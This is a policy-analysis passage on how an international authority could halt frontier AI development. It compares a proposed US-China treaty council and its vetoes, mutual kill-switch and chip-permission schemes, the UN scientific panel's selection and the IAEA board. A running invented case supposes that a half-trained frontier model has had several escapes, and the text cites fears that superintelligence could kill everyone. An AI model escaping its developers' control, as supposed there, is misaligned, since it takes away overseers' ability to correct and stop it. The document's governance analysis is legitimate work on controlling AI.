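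Some countries may also be unable to afford to use their seats, for example if they cannot pay to send an engineer to a three-day hearing. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to take a full part in the UN's next meeting on AI governance.

### A treaty run by two governments

A country can be bound by a body's decisions without having a vote on it. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, want nearly every country to join their proposed agreement but only a few to govern it. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building it until that danger has passed. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

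The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs uncontrolled. The ban would cover all frontier development, since its threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 1047.

Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement run by two bodies. One of them, the Executive Council, would set policy and the budget. Its members would be governments, at first only those of the United States and China. These two governments could invite other countries to join a debate and see secret evidence, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues expected that other powerful countries might join the council later. The council could change its own structure only by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree to a new member.

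The other body, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, review training runs, test models and decide which research is too dangerous to allow. The council would appoint its head, the Director-General, to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. The draft sets no qualifications for the job, so the council could choose an engineer, a diplomat or a retired general. Every country in the agreement would send a representative to the division that classifies research, and for most of them this would be the closest equivalent to a seat.

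These rules make the Director-General depend on both governments. Neither could recall the Director-General alone, because the council acts only by consensus, but either could refuse a second term. If the two could not agree on a successor, the post might stay empty, as seats did on the US nuclear safety board. The council's members would also provide the whole regular budget, so either government could weaken the technical staff by paying late.

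Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. Smaller countries could object that the council can amend the treaty without their votes. These countries could leave, but they would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable their large clusters of AI chips.

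### What one veto can block

Each council member could veto any decision of the technical body, and the council itself could act only if all its members agreed. Whether a veto would make the world safer depends on what the other side wanted to do:

| Decision | Who would normally make it | What the United States or China could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries, in writing | Prevent the run |
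| Pause a run already under way | The technical body | Veto the pause |
| Change a computing limit in an emergency | The Director-General, for 30 days | Make the change lapse after 30 days |
| Raise the limits permanently | The technical body | Keep the old limits |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The council | Prevent the inspection |
| Find that a country broke the agreement | The council | Prevent the finding |

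The veto doesn't threaten the ban on large runs, because the ban is part of the treaty and needs no vote, and either government could veto relaxing it. The veto is more dangerous once a run has lawfully begun, because a government could then use it to block a halt and protect its own laboratory.

In the invented case, the half-trained frontier model would have been illegal from the start unless the technical body had granted an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medicine. Suppose the body had granted one because the model might help find new drugs. After the 4 escapes, the Director-General could order a pause the same day. If the laboratory was American, the US government could veto the order, and China could not restore it. China could ask for a special inspection or a finding that the US had broken the agreement, but the US could block both.

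China's one remaining lawful option would be to act alone. The draft allows any country to do this as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It could sabotage the project's computers or bomb its data centre. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could presumably veto any criticism. Blocking a peaceful pause could therefore leave a frightened government to choose between doing nothing and using force.

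Defenders of the veto can answer that neither country would sign without it. Either country would also find it hard to protect a dangerous training run in secret, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. A US president who vetoed a pause would know that Chinese officials had read the same test results.

One of the vetoes looks unnecessary, though. Scher and colleagues based their special inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, an inspection requested by one country goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it, so no government can block an inspection alone. An AI agreement could copy this rule only if its council had many more than two members, which is a practical reason to admit other countries.

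### Letting any one country stop development

Some designs would let each country stop the others' work without a vote. Finke describes proposals in which countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this, though they left both out of their draft. Each country could install a switch in the other's data centres that would permanently shut them down, or AI chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working.

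In the invented case, China could withhold its permission on the day it learned of the escapes, whatever the US government wanted. This power would remove the main weakness of the council's veto, because a government could no longer protect a dangerous run at home. Governments would also be less tempted to use force.

But the same power could stop safe work. The chips that train a new model may also run older ones that hospitals and banks rely on, so a government could threaten to turn the chips off during a quarrel about trade or Taiwan. The risk grows with the number of countries that hold keys. Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO, 33 countries in all. If each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its key in any month, the chance that at least one would do so that month would be 28 per cent.

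Temporary permissions would do less damage than a permanent switch, but their length would be hard to choose. If each permission lasted 30 days, a dangerous run could continue for weeks after a country refused to renew it. If permissions lasted a day, one failed connection could shut down every data centre. A shared key would probably work best if it covered only large training runs, but that would require chips that can reliably distinguish those runs from other uses.

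Finke assumes for most of the paper that countries will not have this power. They would then obey the agreement mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. Countries would stay only as long as they thought the agreement served them, so Finke would let them leave with four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct, and it would give members time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

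Finke also considers a council of experts whom the member countries would appoint to decide when to relax the limits. A government might disagree with the experts because it worried more about unemployment than about losing control of AI, or because it was less cautious. It might then see the council as a threat to its sovereignty and refuse to join. One remedy is to ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether anyone has solved a particular safety problem.

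### How the UN filled its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how to choose the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may have the same nationality or work for the same organisation. The Secretary-General had to consider expertise, regional balance and gender balance, and give due weight to governments' nominations.

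More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Scientific Panel on AI during an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and sent the list to the General Assembly for approval. They came from 37 countries, according to the list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. China, Germany and the United States had two people each, and the other countries had one each.

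The cap on nationality suits a panel that reviews research, because good scientists live in many countries. It would work less well for a pause authority. The United States and China, which lead frontier development, together have only 4 of the 40 seats. If the panel could order halts by majority vote, those four members could all oppose an order and be easily outvoted, and their governments would probably ignore the order.

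The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The objection was not about a lack of seats, since the United States had two members on the list. If the US government objects this strongly to a panel that can only write reports, it is very unlikely to accept a UN body that could halt development at an American laboratory.

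Ukraine's representative raised concerns about only one expert, Russia's nominee, who reportedly helped to manage a large state-owned bank. But the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not oppose that person without also opposing the other 39. A pause authority should let countries challenge a single candidate, perhaps before a small committee that could ask for a replacement.

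Governments had also argued over their role in choosing experts. Developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating them, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries. Both sides had a point, because governments may distrust a report if they had no part in choosing its writers, but letting them choose every writer may make readers distrust it.

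Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of the large technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States, which equals the number of seats the United States and China hold together. Nationality and employer therefore need separate limits, and the UN's cap of two members per organisation still allows several companies to have members.

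The panel took almost six months to fill after the UN General Assembly created it. It cannot consider military uses of AI. Like the European Commission's panel of 60 experts, it can give advice but has no power to halt AI development.

### Secrets, travel and divided loyalties

Members from several countries would have trouble seeing the same evidence. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, though it can allow foreigners limited access. Unclassified technical evidence can also be off limits, because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Under the June order against Anthropic, a Canadian member of a US pause authority could not have used Fable 5 to check the flaw.

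Congress could write an exception for members, but that would not make intelligence agencies trust them. Agencies that share intelligence usually forbid the recipient to pass it to a third country without permission. If the body had members from ten countries, a British member might have evidence that could be shared with the Americans but not the Brazilians, even though all of them would have to vote on the same halt.

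Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting what each country sees. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre together, and could not take away data or storage devices. Other countries would learn much less. A larger body could let inspectors from a few countries examine the raw evidence, then report their conclusions and any disagreements to every member. The other members would have to trust the inspectors, but would find a conclusion fairly convincing if American and Chinese inspectors agreed on it.

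A government can also stop its own scientists from travelling to meetings by refusing them permission to leave, or stop foreign scientists by refusing them visas. Members could discuss public evidence by video, but not classified logs. A government that wanted to prevent a halt might keep enough members away from the meeting, so each country should name a substitute who already lives near the authority.

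Members also need to know whom they represent. Those on the UN panel speak for themselves, not their governments, and UN officials neither direct their work nor approve their findings. This suits people who estimate danger, because their estimates should not depend on a government's instructions. But scientists serving in a personal capacity cannot promise, as government representatives can, that their countries will cut off a laboratory's power, which is why the seats on Scher and colleagues' council belong to governments.

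A member's promise to act independently may also mean little if the member can be punished at home. A government that controls universities could end a scientist's career over one vote, and even in a democracy, a member who helped to halt a popular company's AI development might lose a research grant.

Publishing each member's estimate of the danger by name would be riskier in an international authority than in a national body, because a hostile government would know whom to punish. The authority could instead publish the estimates without names and keep the signed versions sealed for some years. The public would see the range of estimates, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, but no government would know which one came from its own citizen.

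### The atomic agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with many of these problems since 1957. It monitors more than 700 nuclear sites around the world, and its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a country has broken its promises. Scher and colleagues wrote that their council emulates this board, though they attributed it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a separate agreement. The two bodies have much less in common than that suggests:

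| | Proposed AI council | IAEA board |
|---|---|---|
| Number of seats | 2 at first | 35 |
| Which countries get them | The United States and China, plus any they both accept | 13 of the most advanced in nuclear technology, chosen by the outgoing board, and 22 that all the agency's members elect |
| Most decisions | Consensus | A majority of those voting |
| Choice of Director-General | The council | The board, with the approval of all the agency's members |

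The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute divides the elected seats on its board among regions, so countries with little nuclear technology still get some. Each year the board gives other seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so newcomers can join. If an AI agreement used the same method and India reached the frontier, India could get a seat without asking the United States and China to amend a treaty.

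No country has a veto on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 2025 the board declared, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, even though Russia and China voted against the decision. Under the rules of the proposed AI council, China's vote alone would have blocked it.

The board can also move quickly once it has decided to act. In February 2006 it held a three-day special meeting and voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The authority also has three days in the invented case. But by then more than three years had passed since the first public reports of Iran's secret sites, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

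Great powers accept majority voting on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board partly because the board cannot force anyone to do much. It can tell a country to correct a breach, withdraw the agency's help and report the case to the UN Security Council. No country can veto the board's finding that a breach occurred, but any of five countries can veto the Security Council's response. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran without going through the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the board voted that Iran was in breach, though it must have planned the attack earlier, and the United States joined in nine days later.

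An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way and still act faster. A board of about 35 countries would decide by majority whether a training run had broken agreed limits, using reports from a small team of inspectors. Each country that hosts frontier development would pass a law requiring its national authority to stop a run for 14 days after such a finding. The national members would then decide whether to extend the halt, and would have to publish their reasons if they let the run resume.

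Under this arrangement, other countries could force a short halt at American laboratories, but American members would decide whether to impose a longer one. Congress could repeal its law at any time, and the current US government would probably refuse to pass one. But a government that would never let foreigners close a laboratory might accept a two-week stop if China's laboratories faced the same rule.
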